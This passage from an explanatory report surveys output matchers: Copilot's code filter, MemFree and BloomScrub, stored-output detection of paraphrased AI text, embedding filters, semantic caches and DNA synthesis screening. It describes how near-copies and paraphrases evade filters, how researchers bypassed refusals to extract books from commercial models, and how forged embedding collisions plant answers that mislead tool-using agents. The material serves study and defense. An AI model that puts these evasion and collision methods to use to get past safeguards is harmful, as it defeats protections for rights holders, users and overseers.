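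Companies had also worried about security and cost. According to Martin, Ofcom said its rules would not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, but that high costs or the need to redesign a service would not alone exempt it. Small services can cut the cost of matching by using ready-made tools such as the IWF's *Image Intercept*. Reviewing a classifier's false alarms is an ongoing expense, which is a good reason to start with the largest social networks, although some file-sharing services have few staff.

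Errors become more serious under a separate Ofcom measure, which says platforms that host users' content should permanently ban adults found to be sharing CSAM. Ofcom allows exceptions for victims, and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images, because someone could send CSAM to harass the recipient. These exceptions do not cover a user whose lawful picture was wrongly flagged by a classifier. That user has to rely on human review before the ban and a working appeal after it.

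The measures would also leave a gap at AI services. If someone generates an abuse image in a private session, the rule on uncataloged images would apparently not apply, because nobody has shared the image publicly. Preventing such images then depends on the developer's own safeguards. Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate abuse material, but the IWF wants binding legislation requiring companies to build AI systems that cannot produce such material, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

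## GitHub Copilot and MemFree: blocking word-for-word copies

AI developers also run matchers on the text and code that their models write. The catalogs for these matchers list private or copyrighted text rather than dangerous content. Most of this text comes from the model's own training data, which language models sometimes memorize and repeat. Researchers have studied these matchers more closely than any others that check a model's output.

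### What Copilot's filter compares

GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, offers an assistant called Copilot that suggests code while a programmer types. In June 2022 GitHub added an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters (three or four lines of typical code) that match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks, according to its *Preview* (2022).

The current filter works in much the same way. It compares about 150 characters, made up of the suggestion and the code around it, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so recently published code may be missing. If the user has chosen "Block", Copilot hides matches and near matches, though GitHub does not explain how close a near match has to be. If the user allows matches, Copilot links to the public code and names its license.

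Fewer than 1% of Copilot's suggestions typically match public code, and a match does not prove copying. To check that the feature works, GitHub tells users to have Copilot write FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that many programmers have solved in nearly the same way. The sample results list several matches under different licenses. Anyone can add to the catalog by publishing code, so the repository named in a match may not be the source.

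Some versions of Copilot cannot block matches. Copilot's coding agent, which works through tasks in the background, keeps matching code even when the user has chosen "Block" and only highlights it in a log, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). The user then has to read the log and decide what to remove.

### How MemFree checks each token

GitHub has not published Copilot's filtering algorithm or training data. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a matcher called MemFree to study this kind of filter on models with public training data. They described it in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), and a revised version of the paper appeared at a conference in 2023.

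A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible token a probability. MemFree's catalog contains runs of ten consecutive tokens, called 10-grams, from the training data. Before the model emits a token, MemFree checks whether the catalog contains the 10-gram that the token would complete. If it does, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses another.

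A filter that rejects finished text can leave the user with nothing, because a model that assigns very high probability to a memorized passage will produce it again on the next attempt. MemFree avoids this by changing only the tokens that would complete a sequence on the blocklist.

The training set, the Pile, contains about 800 gigabytes of text, too much to search at every step. Ippolito and colleagues therefore stored its 10-grams in a Bloom filter, a compact structure for testing whether a set contains an item.

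A Bloom filter starts as a row of m bits, all 0. To add an item, the program runs it through k hash functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets the bits in those positions to 1. To test an item, it computes the item's positions the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the item is not in the set. If all are 1, the item is probably in the set, but other items may have set those bits instead.

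A Bloom filter therefore never misses a stored item, but it sometimes reports one that isn't there. Adding N items sets bits kN times, and the chance that a given bit is still 0 afterwards is about e^(−kN/m). A false positive requires all k bits to be 1, so its probability is about

(1 − e^(−kN/m))^k.

With 10 bits per item and 7 hash functions, kN/m is 0.7 and e^(−0.7) is about 0.497. The false-positive rate is then (1 − 0.497)⁷, or about 0.8%. Storing the text of a 10-gram instead would take about 320 bits, at four characters per token and eight bits per character.

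Ippolito and colleagues used 7 hash functions and accepted a false-positive rate of 1%. They stored only the 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the Pile, because models mostly memorize repeated text. This reduced the filter from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6. A single processor core could test 10,000 sequences in about 50 milliseconds, and a 50-token output needed 42 tests on average.

A false positive also does less harm here than in matching against a catalog of abuse images, because the model just uses its second-ranked token once and nobody is accused of anything. A leaked filter would be a more serious problem if the catalog listed private text, because anyone could check whether it contained a passage they had guessed, as with a leaked catalog of image hashes.

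### Near-copies that passed the filter

The main tests used GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. When given the beginnings of passages from the Pile, the largest model continued more than 12,000 of them word for word. With MemFree, it did so for only four, all of which were missing from the catalog because they occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile.

Many outputs were still obvious copies. MemFree usually changed fewer than five of the 50 tokens in an output. For example, the model wrote "Wildife" for "Wildlife", "claims" for "claim", or "&" for "and". In 0.16% of cases, the output was noticeably closer to the original with MemFree than without it.

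Copilot's filter had the same weakness. With blocking turned on, Copilot would not complete a famous function from the video game Quake in its usual form. But when the code already in the file followed another style, such as French variable names, Copilot wrote the rest of the function in that style and the filter let it through. Even when the researchers changed nothing, Copilot sometimes altered some capital letters or made a small mistake while continuing a widely copied text, so the result no longer matched. These tests date from 2022, so the current filter may do better, although GitHub said even then that it caught near matches.

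Two harmless sentences show how little has to change:

*The old baker opened his shop before sunrise on every market day.*

*The old baker opened the shop before sunrise on each market day.*

Ten of the 12 words in each sentence are the same and in the same places, but the longest runs they share are four words long. A matcher that catalogs every five-word sequence in the first sentence would therefore find nothing in the second. MemFree uses 10-grams, so changing one token in every ten is enough, and a copy that is 90% identical can pass.

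### Why the model supplies the variation

To evade an image matcher, a person has to alter the picture, but a language model alters the copied text on its own, even when the user isn't trying to evade the filter and may not know it exists.

Suppose a model has memorized the first sentence about the baker and reaches the word after "on". It gives "every" a probability of 90%, "each" 6%, and all other words together 4%. If the filter blocks "every", the probability of "each" rises to 6/(6 + 4), or 60%. The most likely replacement is usually a close substitute because the model has learned which words fit. After "each", the memorized ending is still the most likely continuation because almost all the preceding text matches the original. The filter therefore pushes the model toward the closest version of the passage that isn't in the catalog.

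Rejecting finished outputs and regenerating them has a similar effect, because the filter discards exact copies and keeps the first near-copy.

Near-copies can be much more likely than exact copies even without a filter. For one passage, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) calculated about a 0.07% chance of an exact copy and about a 41% chance of a copy within five edits. For another, the chance of an exact copy was zero, but the chance of a copy within two edits was 64%, mainly because the model hyphenated the text differently. These two examples do not give an average. Ippolito and colleagues found that counting near-copies as well as exact ones could as much as double the number of passages a model appeared to have memorized.

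### How long a listed sequence should be

Cataloging shorter sequences forces the model to make more changes, but it also blocks more ordinary phrases. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) tested MemFree with sequences of 6, 12 and 24 tokens. The 24-token sequences barely made the answers less useful but blocked the least copying. MemFree failed to block near-copies at all three lengths.

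Even ten tokens can be too short for text full of long names. Ippolito and colleagues checked how often the reference answers for standard language tasks contained a listed 10-gram. Among summaries of American bills, 88.6% did, partly because of phrases such as "Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974". MemFree would have prevented a model from producing those summaries exactly.

The filter's errors explain part of that result. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a 200-token summary would contain at least one wrongly flagged 10-gram about 85% of the time. For summaries of scientific papers, 86.8% of the reference answers triggered the filter, but only 1.38% of their 10-grams did, so roughly seven in ten of the flagged 10-grams were probably errors. A larger filter would prevent most of these errors, but it would still block the long names.

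A study from ETH Zurich found that up to 15% of some language models' output matched text already on the internet, according to heise's *Autocomplete*. Blocking all of it would make a model much less useful, and some of it is bound to be standard wording that nobody owns.

Some near-copies are easy to catch without changing the length. If the program converts everything to lowercase and removes punctuation and spaces before matching, a copy that differs only in those respects becomes an exact match. This does not help when the model replaces one word with another.

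### Rewriting matched passages

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presented BloomScrub, a newer defense that replaces more of the text. BloomScrub checks the answer after the model finishes it. It finds copied parts with a Bloom filter containing every 25-character sequence in the protected texts, then joins overlapping matches into longer quotes. If any quote is too long, a second model receives a list of the quotes and rewrites the answer, and BloomScrub checks the new version. If several attempts fail, it can refuse to answer.

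Joining the matches also protects against the Bloom filter's errors. A 100-character quote contains 76 overlapping sequences of 25 characters, and the filter has to report all of them for the quote to count as a match. Even if it wrongly reported 1% of sequences, 76 independent errors in a row would practically never happen.

The researchers trained a model on 28,000 New York Times articles, then gave it the opening of each article to continue. They repeated the test with 10,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. BloomScrub cut the share of answers containing a quote of more than 100 characters from about 20% to 0.0% for the New York Times and 0.1% for CNN and the Daily Mail.

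| Protection | Longest overlap with the original, New York Times | Longest overlap, CNN and Daily Mail | Accuracy on factual questions, New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 542 characters | 314 characters | 47.9% |
| MemFree | 73 characters | 164 characters | 45.0% |
| BloomScrub | 54 characters | 50 characters | 47.8% |

BloomScrub's answers also differed much more from the original wording than MemFree's did, because the second model rewrote whole passages instead of replacing single tokens. Quotes of more than 50 characters remained in 10.9% of the New York Times answers. Many contained names with no sensible rewording, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints". Refusing to answer in those cases removed the remaining quotes but made the answers somewhat less relevant on average.

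BloomScrub with refusals can guarantee that no cataloged quote above the limit reaches the user, because a Bloom filter never misses a stored item. The guarantee does not cover paraphrases or texts missing from the catalog. The method also makes users wait for the check and any rewriting, whereas MemFree can release each token as the model writes it.

Other defenses don't check the output against a catalog. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a model's word choices can depart from those of a smaller model trained only on openly licensed text. The smaller model has not memorized the protected books, so it assigns low probability to their exact wording. This removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the two models. The method suits a developer who cannot list every protected work, but it cannot directly block a particular passage.

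Training a model not to copy can damage its other answers. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer refusing over copying text. Word-for-word copying almost disappeared, but 58% of the model's answers to factual questions became repetitive loops. Another defense monitored the model's internal activity and stopped nearly all close retellings, but it refused 84% of the questions about events in the books.

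### Book text from deployed models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that four commercial AI services let through long stretches of copyrighted books in tests from August and September 2025. The researchers counted only nearly exact passages with at least 100 matching words, and allowed small gaps because the copies were rarely perfect.

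| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These were the best results for a book chosen because another model had memorized it well. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers used different settings for each service, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. All four models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

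Near-copying alone cannot explain why so much text got through. The longest passage from Gemini was 9,070 words, and a nearly exact passage of that length almost certainly contains many exact runs of more than 150 characters. A matcher like Copilot's could have caught these if its catalog included the book. Gemini's safeguard against reciting copyrighted text sometimes returned an empty reply, but the researchers got past it. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but an outsider cannot tell whether a matcher or the model's training caused the refusal.

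A separate study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), reports that models with additional training reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Output filters reduced some of Gemini's scores in that study.

Recovering the Harry Potter book from Claude cost about $120, so extraction is a poor way to pirate a novel, but the legal risk to developers is more serious. A German court ruled against OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics almost exactly, and OpenAI appealed. If that reasoning stands, blocking only word-for-word copies will not be enough to protect developers.

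Ahmed and colleagues also noticed that much of the text they did not count as copied repeated the books' characters, plots and themes in different words. A list of word sequences cannot catch these retellings, so a matcher would have to compare meaning.

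## Matching text by meaning: stored outputs and embedding filters

A matcher that compares meaning could catch the retellings that pass word-for-word filters such as MemFree. Some of the largest tests of this idea aimed to recognize AI-generated text rather than harmful content. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed that a company running a language model store all of the model's outputs. A teacher who suspected a student of using the model could submit the student's essay, and the company would search its store for the output closest in meaning. Rewording the output should not help the student, since the content would stay the same.

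### How the search works

The company computes an embedding f(yᵢ) for each stored output yᵢ and another for the submitted text y′. The score is the highest cosine similarity between the submitted text and anything in the store:

score = maxᵢ cos(f(y′), f(yᵢ)).

If the score is above a threshold T, the company reports that its model wrote the text. An unchanged output always scores 1, and a paraphrase scores somewhat lower. In each test, Krishna and colleagues set T so that the search wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts.

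One of the two similarity measures tested was an embedding model trained on paraphrases. Two human translations of the same paragraph scored 0.76 on average, while two different paragraphs from the same book scored only 0.09. The model could therefore distinguish texts with the same content from texts that only shared a subject.

The other measure used BM25, a standard search method that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. BM25 picked out the closest stored output, and the score was the overlap between the words of the two texts:

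overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in the first text + words in the second).

The two sentences about the baker have no five-word sequence in common, but they share 10 of their 12 words, an overlap of 20/24, or about 0.83. Counting shared words in any order therefore finds a near-copy that a filter for exact sequences misses.

### Detection after one paraphrase

To test detectors, the researchers built DIPPER, a model that rewrites whole paragraphs and lets the user choose how much to change the words and their order. They trained it on different English translations of the same novels. DetectGPT, a detector that looks for statistical traces of AI writing, caught 70.3% of the passages that an older model, GPT-2 XL, had written to continue Wikipedia text. After the heaviest paraphrasing, it caught 4.6%. The paraphrases mostly kept the original meaning, since at least 88% of them in these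 tests scored higher for similarity than a typical human paraphrase.

The table shows how often several detectors recognized GPT-2 XL's long answers to questions. The store contained 9,000 outputs from three models. The watermark in the first row is a hidden statistical pattern that the model adds as it writes.

| Detector | Original answers | After heavy paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
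| DetectGPT | 74.9% | 7.6% |
| OpenAI's text classifier | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| Stored outputs, compared by embedding | 100% | 75.4% |
| Stored outputs, compared by shared words | 100% | 95.2% |

Surprisingly, counting words with BM25 worked better than comparing embeddings on paraphrased texts. This is probably because paraphrases keep names, numbers and technical terms, which have no good synonyms, and BM25 gives such rare words the most weight. Translating the text into another language would mostly remove this advantage.

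The search also worked with much larger stores. As the store grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, detection of paraphrased book passages fell only from 98.3% to 97.3%, while detection of Wikipedia-style passages fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. A larger store needs a stricter threshold to keep false positives at 1%, just as a larger image catalog does.

Text length mattered more than the size of the store. The search found less than a quarter of paraphrases when given only their first 20 words, and its performance leveled off at about 50 words. A short text contains too little to distinguish it from others on the same subject.

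Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a month of ChatGPT's outputs would take up 5 terabytes, about the capacity of a portable hard disk. Searching 15 million outputs took one second on an ordinary processor, so searching the month's 2 billion would take a little over two minutes. That is fast enough for a teacher, and a company could shorten it by dividing the search among many machines.

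### Repeated paraphrase

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argue that detection becomes harder as AI writing grows more like human writing. They proved a limit on the performance of any detector D:

AUROC(D) ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human text. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of the two kinds of text differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.2, the limit on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

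Krishna and colleagues correctly replied that this result does not apply to a store of outputs, because the search doesn't depend on how human a text looks. The proof covers detectors that judge a text by its wording alone, while the search also uses a record of what the model wrote. Even if AI and human essays were statistically identical, a 300-word essay that exactly matched a stored output would almost certainly have come from the model, unless both had copied the same famous text.

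Enough rewording can still prevent a search from matching a passage to its stored original. In a later version of their paper, Sadasivan and colleagues ran news passages through DIPPER five times. The search matched almost all of them after one round but fewer than about 60% after five. The store held only the 1,000 AI-written passages used in the test, and the search would probably have matched fewer with millions of stored outputs and the same false positive rate.

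Human raters found that repeated paraphrasing caused some drift in meaning, but less than Krishna and colleagues implied when they predicted it would change the meaning too much to be useful. Raters gave 4 or 5 points out of 5 for preserving the content to about 70% of DIPPER's paraphrases over all five rounds, and to 61% in the fifth round.

These ratings don't show whether the passages that escaped the search kept their meaning. After five rounds of paraphrasing, roughly 40% of passages escaped and 39% had lost noticeable content, but the raters judged text from a different model than the one in the search test. The passages that escaped may be mostly those whose meaning had changed, in which case the search did better than its detection rate suggests. Sadasivan and colleagues expect paraphrasing models to improve and lose less quality, which seems likely, since all their paraphrasers date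 from 2023 or earlier.

An attacker could also keep rewording a text until the detector no longer flags it. Krishna and colleagues respond that because only the company can search its store, it can limit the number of searches and admit only verified users, such as teachers. These limits are a good defense against trial and error, but they don't affect someone who paraphrases a text five times in advance without needing to query the detector.

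*SEFD* (2024), a later detector that also uses stored outputs, improved detection of paraphrases less than detection of exact copies. With a weak embedding model, it could wrongly match human-written answers to stored outputs. Adding newly detected AI text to the store helped it recognize later paraphrases.

Detectors that don't check text against stored outputs remain vulnerable to rewording. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which translating, summarizing or paraphrasing AI text reduced the accuracy of trained detectors by about 12 to 13 percentage points. Plagiarism checkers, which have always compared texts with a collection, increasingly use embeddings to find paraphrased and translated copies, according to *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism* (2025).

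### From AI text to harmful text

Unlike a store of everything the model has written, a catalog of harmful text contains only what somebody has found. The detection rates of 80% to 97% therefore apply, at best, to paraphrases of cataloged items.

The false-positive rate is a bigger obstacle. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that even 1% is probably too high for checking essays. On a service that produces 100 million outputs a day, a 1% rate would mean about a million false flags a day. Their main results do not show how many paraphrases would still match at a threshold strict enough for such a service.

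The result on short texts probably carries over. A threat or a slogan may have fewer than 20 words, and a matcher that compares meaning will have trouble matching a paraphrase of it. The success of BM25 also suggests that a filter should compare rare words as well as embeddings, at least when the catalog and the outputs are in the same language.

In the tests, human texts did not usually match the AI texts, although they answered the same questions or continued the same passages. This is encouraging for harmful-text catalogs, because it suggests that innocent text on the same subject as an entry would not usually match it. However, some innocent text is more similar to harmful text than the human texts were to the AI texts, because people quote harmful text, report on it and warn against it.

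A store of outputs could also help after a harmful text starts circulating. If the text came from a company's own model, the company could search the store for the original output and for similar outputs it gave to other users. It could not trace text from an open-weight model running on a user's own computer.

To match text against its model's past outputs, a company would have to keep its users' conversations, which Sadasivan and colleagues consider a serious privacy problem. Even a search that returns only yes or no could let outsiders test whether the model had written a particular private text. Krishna and colleagues suggest removing private details and limiting access. A catalog of harmful texts doesn't require keeping all those conversations, because its keeper can store only the items that reviewers have judged harmful.

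### How an embedding filter goes wrong

An embedding filter applies the same rule to a model's outputs, flagging any whose similarity to the nearest cataloged example is above a threshold.

Suppose a bakery wants its AI assistant never to reveal the recipe for a secret glaze. The catalog contains one entry:

*To make the Harbor Bakery glaze, simmer honey with orange peel for ten minutes, then stir in butter.*

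In this example, an embedding has three numbers, which measure how strongly a text concerns the bakery's glaze, how much it reads like cooking instructions, and how much it reads like news. The catalog entry has the embedding (4, 3, 0). The numbers in real embeddings rarely have such simple meanings.

| New output | Embedding | Similarity to the entry | Flagged at 0.85? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *For Harbor Bakery's glaze, gently heat honey and orange peel for ten minutes and add butter.* | (4, 2, 0) | 0.98 | Yes, correctly |
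| *Harbor Bakery is suing a former employee who leaked the recipe for its honey and orange glaze.* | (4, 1, 1) | 0.90 | Yes, wrongly |
| *Simmer the honey and the peel for ten minutes.* | (1, 3, 0) | 0.82 | No, although it reveals a step |

No threshold gets all three right, because the innocent news report is closer to the entry than the revealing cooking step is. Raising the threshold to 0.95 clears the report but still misses the step, while lowering it to 0.80 catches the step but still flags the report.

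A warning about a harmful text causes the same error as the news report, because it shares that text's subject and much of its vocabulary. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of systems that reuse stored answers, explains that embeddings can lose the details that separate two very similar texts. An added condition or instruction can change what a question requires while barely changing its embedding.

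Like the single cooking step, other versions of the recipe can escape the filter. A summary that lists only "honey, orange peel, butter" no longer reads like instructions, and an embedding model trained mainly on English may place a Spanish translation far from the original. A recipe spread over several answers can pass because each answer contains only a fragment. Embedding the whole conversation can reduce this last problem. Krishna and colleagues suggest something similar for text that a model writes in pieces.

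A filter needs to split a long output into parts before embedding it. If a cataloged recipe takes up one paragraph of a ten-paragraph essay on baking, the other nine will dominate the essay's embedding. The filter can embed each paragraph separately, but it then makes ten times as many comparisons, and each one could produce a false match.

Developers usually choose the threshold by trial and error. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) used 0.85 to select paraphrases for training an AI-text detector, because lower thresholds let in rewrites that had changed the meaning and higher ones excluded useful variety. That value applies to one embedding model and one purpose, so developers would have to find a different one for a harmful-text filter.

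Gilhuly describes an embedding filter from the software company Arize that checks users' prompts, not model outputs, for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. In the company's own test, the filter missed 13.57% of 656 such attempts and wrongly flagged 13.95% of 2,000 ordinary prompts. Blocking one ordinary prompt in seven would make a service unpleasant to use, so a filter with these error rates could at most select prompts for a closer check.

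### When matching beats a classifier

Matching by meaning is most useful when harmful content is too new for anyone to have trained a classifier on it. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok uses the method on videos. Moderators or a program select a few typical videos from a new harmful trend, and the system compares new uploads with them. The embeddings can represent a video's text as well as its pictures.

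On three new trends, the matcher found between 95.8% and 100% of the videos, compared with between 0.9% and 2.1% for the existing classifier. The trends included only 486 videos in total, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers looked for videos that both systems had missed. With the matcher, TikTok could respond to a new trend within a day, while updating the classifier took an average of five days.

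The comparison is a fair test of speed, but the classifier had never seen these trends, so it doesn't show how well a classifier could do given the same examples. The result also depended on embeddings built for this task. Liang and colleagues trained theirs on 430 million videos, using labels to place videos with the same kind of risk close together and similar-looking videos with different labels apart. Across four moderation tasks, 69% to 89% of the 200 nearest matches were correct. With CLIP, a widely used way of training embeddings, 9% to 56% were correct.

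Training of this kind could help with the bakery's news report, because the model learns from the labels that a report and a recipe are different even when they share a subject. A company that uses a ready-made embedding model doesn't get this benefit.

Meta combined the two approaches in a text classifier, described in *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024). The classifier searches a library for the two safe and two unsafe examples nearest to a new prompt, then gives them to a language model, which decides whether the prompt is unsafe. The safe examples show the model what harmless prompts look like when they resemble unsafe ones, which a catalog of only harmful items cannot do.

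Adding 1,691 examples to the library, without retraining the classifier, raised its score on an unfamiliar set of prompts from 0.229 to 0.791. The score averages precision over all levels of recall, and 1 is perfect. Updating the library takes minutes to hours, while retraining usually takes days to weeks.

The size of that improvement may be misleading. The new examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts, and all the safe texts in this set were photo captions, so the classifier could have done well partly by learning to recognize captions. On a second dataset, the new examples raised its score from 0.917 to 0.985.

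Later tests suggest that examples do not always help. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), looking up earlier decisions helped two moderation systems judge posts from the social network Bluesky, but it made one of them worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones in two collections of offensive language. *Case as Judge* (2026) also bases decisions on earlier cases, and it reports that the method's performance depends on whether the library of cases is accurate, balanced, up to date and broad enough.

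### Adding generated variants

A language model can write many variants of a harmful text before anyone else does, and a company can add them to its catalog or use them to train a classifier. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured the benefit on prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. For each of six kinds of attack, they took one successful example and had a model write up to 1,000 similar prompts. They tested several filters on new attacks of the same kinds, including versions that differed from anything in the training data.

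| Filter | Effect of adding generated variants |
|---|---|
| Language model retrained as a classifier | Share of successful attacks fell from 12% to about 1.3% |
| Simpler classifier trained on embeddings | Share roughly halved |
| Text patterns written by a language model | Share roughly halved |

The variants cut successful attacks to about a ninth for the retrained language model and to about half for the other two filters. The weaker filters also lost more of their effectiveness on unfamiliar versions of an attack. The retrained model only minimally increased refusals of ordinary prompts.

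None of these filters simply compares a prompt with its nearest stored example. The embedding filter learned a boundary between harmful and ordinary prompts, using information from both. A matcher with only harmful entries would have less information and would probably do no better. The experiment tested prompts, so its results may not hold for outputs.

Peng's and TikTok's results are compatible because matching outperforms a classifier that has not been trained on the new material, but the classifier can do better once it is retrained. A service could add an example to its catalog on the first day, then generate variants and retrain the classifier over the following days.

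Adding the variants directly to a catalog increases false alarms, a problem that training avoids. Suppose each entry wrongly matches one innocent output in 10 billion. On a service with 100 million outputs a day, a catalog of 1,000 harmful texts would raise about ten false alarms a day. With 1,000 variants of each text, the catalog would have a million entries and could raise up to 10,000 a day. The real increase should be smaller, because variants of one text tend to resemble the same innocent outputs. But a useful variant has to match texts that the original does not, so it can still add false alarms.

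Faulty variants also do more harm in a catalog than in a classifier's training data. Peng and colleagues note that the generating model often failed to copy the attack faithfully, and one of their examples is just a question about how to build an emergency warning device. A classifier can tolerate some mislabeled examples if most are correct, but a matcher flags everything close to a faulty entry, so someone should check the variants before adding them.

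Peng and colleagues warn that a quick response may not be enough when one harmful output can do serious damage. The first example has to get through before anyone can catalog it, as happened with the Christchurch video. Variants generated from that example then protect against similar outputs that come later.

### Unrelated texts that match

An attacker can also forge a match between texts with unrelated meanings. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) attacked models that compare texts for similarity, using full knowledge of each model. Two paraphrase-detection models labeled about 97% of the forged texts as paraphrases of unrelated sentences. In another test, a model that embeds each text separately and compares the embeddings ranked a forged reply first among the possible replies 99.8% of the time.

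Most of these texts were gibberish, which a service can filter out by measuring how unlikely the wording is in ordinary language. In the paraphrase tests, such a filter could remove 90% of the gibberish without discarding any real sentences.

The researchers also made forgeries that read more naturally, and 88.8% to 98.6% of these succeeded. A fluency filter strict enough to remove 90% of them would also have discarded 20.5% of the real sentences in one collection and 94.9% in the other. Such filters are therefore a weak defense against a careful forger, although a human reviewer would see at once that the matched texts are unrelated.

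In 2020, changing the model offered some protection against forgeries. Of the forgeries made to fool one paraphrase model, 64.5% also fooled a version of it trained from a different random start, but none fooled a model built on a different base model. More recent attacks on embeddings transfer to other models much better.

### Forged matches in semantic caches

The recent attacks target semantic caches, which save money by reusing stored answers. If one user asks for the capital of France and another asks which city is France's capital, the cache can give both the same answer without running the language model twice. The cache uses the same matching rule as an embedding filter, but compares new questions with stored questions instead of cataloged texts. A forged match can therefore give one user the answer to someone else's unrelated question.

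Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, tested such forgeries without access to the cache's embedding model or threshold. Their best attack had a success rate of 86.9% on 50 ordinary questions. On commercial caching services, the rate was 80.6% for Amazon's and 88.3% for Microsoft's. Without the attack, no question received a planted answer.

In tests, between 49.8% and 86.9% of forgeries made with one embedding model still worked on another, depending on the pair. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret would therefore offer only partial protection.

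The consequences are worse when an AI system acts on the stored answer. In a test of systems that use software tools, the attack reduced the share of correct results from 87.0% to 3.2%. In a trading simulation, a user asked about market news and the system sold shares because it had reused the attacker's entry.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this weakness, like that of perceptual hashes, is inherent in matching by similarity. They also give a lower limit on errors. If a cache reuses an answer for a share h of questions, but the answer is correct for only a share g, then

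share of matches that are wrong ≥ 1 − g/h.

For example, if the cache matches 25% of questions but a stored answer would be correct for only 20%, at least a fifth of the matches are wrong. The same formula applies to a filter that flags more outputs than there are harmful ones.

Forging a match with a catalog of harmful text should be harder than attacking a cache, because users normally cannot add entries to the catalog. The forger has to know or guess a text that is already in it, and a forged match would usually result in a blocked answer or a false alarm.

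A store of outputs is much more exposed to spoofing, because anyone who uses the model adds to it. Sadasivan and colleagues found that an attacker could make a human-written text match every time. In their example, a teacher has the model rewrite a student's essay, which puts a close copy into the store and makes the student's own essay appear to come from the model.

Comparing dates could expose this trick, since a stored output newer than the essay cannot be its source. Krishna and colleagues propose letting users limit the search to the period when a text was probably written. To protect the student, the company would have to enforce the limit itself, using the date the student handed in the essay.

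A catalog would have a similar weakness if the filter automatically added every flagged output as a new entry, because one forged or accidental match could then lead to more false matches. Reviewing entries before adding them prevents this, and it also keeps out faulty variants that a language model writes.

Mixing a secret string into each question before computing its embedding reduced the success rate of the forgery attack on caches by at most 21 percentage points. Giving every user a separate cache stops attacks on other users but lets the system reuse far fewer answers. *LaCache* (2026) reports a defense that reduced the success rate of one type of attack to zero at nearly normal speed, though results may differ for other types.

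A filter for harmful text has the easier option of sending each match to a second model that reads the output and the cataloged text in full, because only a small share of outputs should match anything in the catalog. The second model can recognize a forged match or a news report that the embeddings confused with the original, but it never receives the translations and fragments that failed to match.

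## DNA synthesis screening and AI-redesigned proteins

Companies that make DNA to order also use matchers. Before building and shipping a molecule, most large companies compare the customer's genetic sequence with a catalog of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Synthesis is a good point for a check because it turns a digital design into physical material. In 2025, researchers showed that AI tools could redesign cataloged proteins so that some matchers missed them. The researchers had helped repair the matchers before publishing.

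### How a company compares an order with the catalog

A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acids, and a gene specifies their order. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Screening software can check either the DNA a customer requests or the protein it codes for.

The simplest measure of similarity is sequence identity, the share of positions at which two aligned chains have the same amino acid. If two chains of 200 amino acids match at 160 positions, their identity is 80%. Two random chains would match at about 5% of positions if all 20 amino acids were equally common.

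According to *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026), screening software usually searches a large database of both harmful and harmless sequences, and flags an order if its best match is a sequence of concern. Unlike image matching, this rule clears an order that resembles a harmful gene if the order resembles a harmless one more closely.

Catalogs define most sequences of concern by the organism they come from, so a harmless gene from a regulated organism can raise a false alarm, while a harmful gene from an unregulated one can pass. US guidance published in the Federal Register (2023) recommended that screening eventually cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Companies also check who their customers are, which can stop a suspicious buyer whose order matches nothing in the catalog.

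A protein can keep its shape, and perhaps its function, while many of its amino acids change. A matcher that compares sequences can therefore miss a redesigned protein, just as a text matcher can miss a paraphrase.

### The Paraphrase Project

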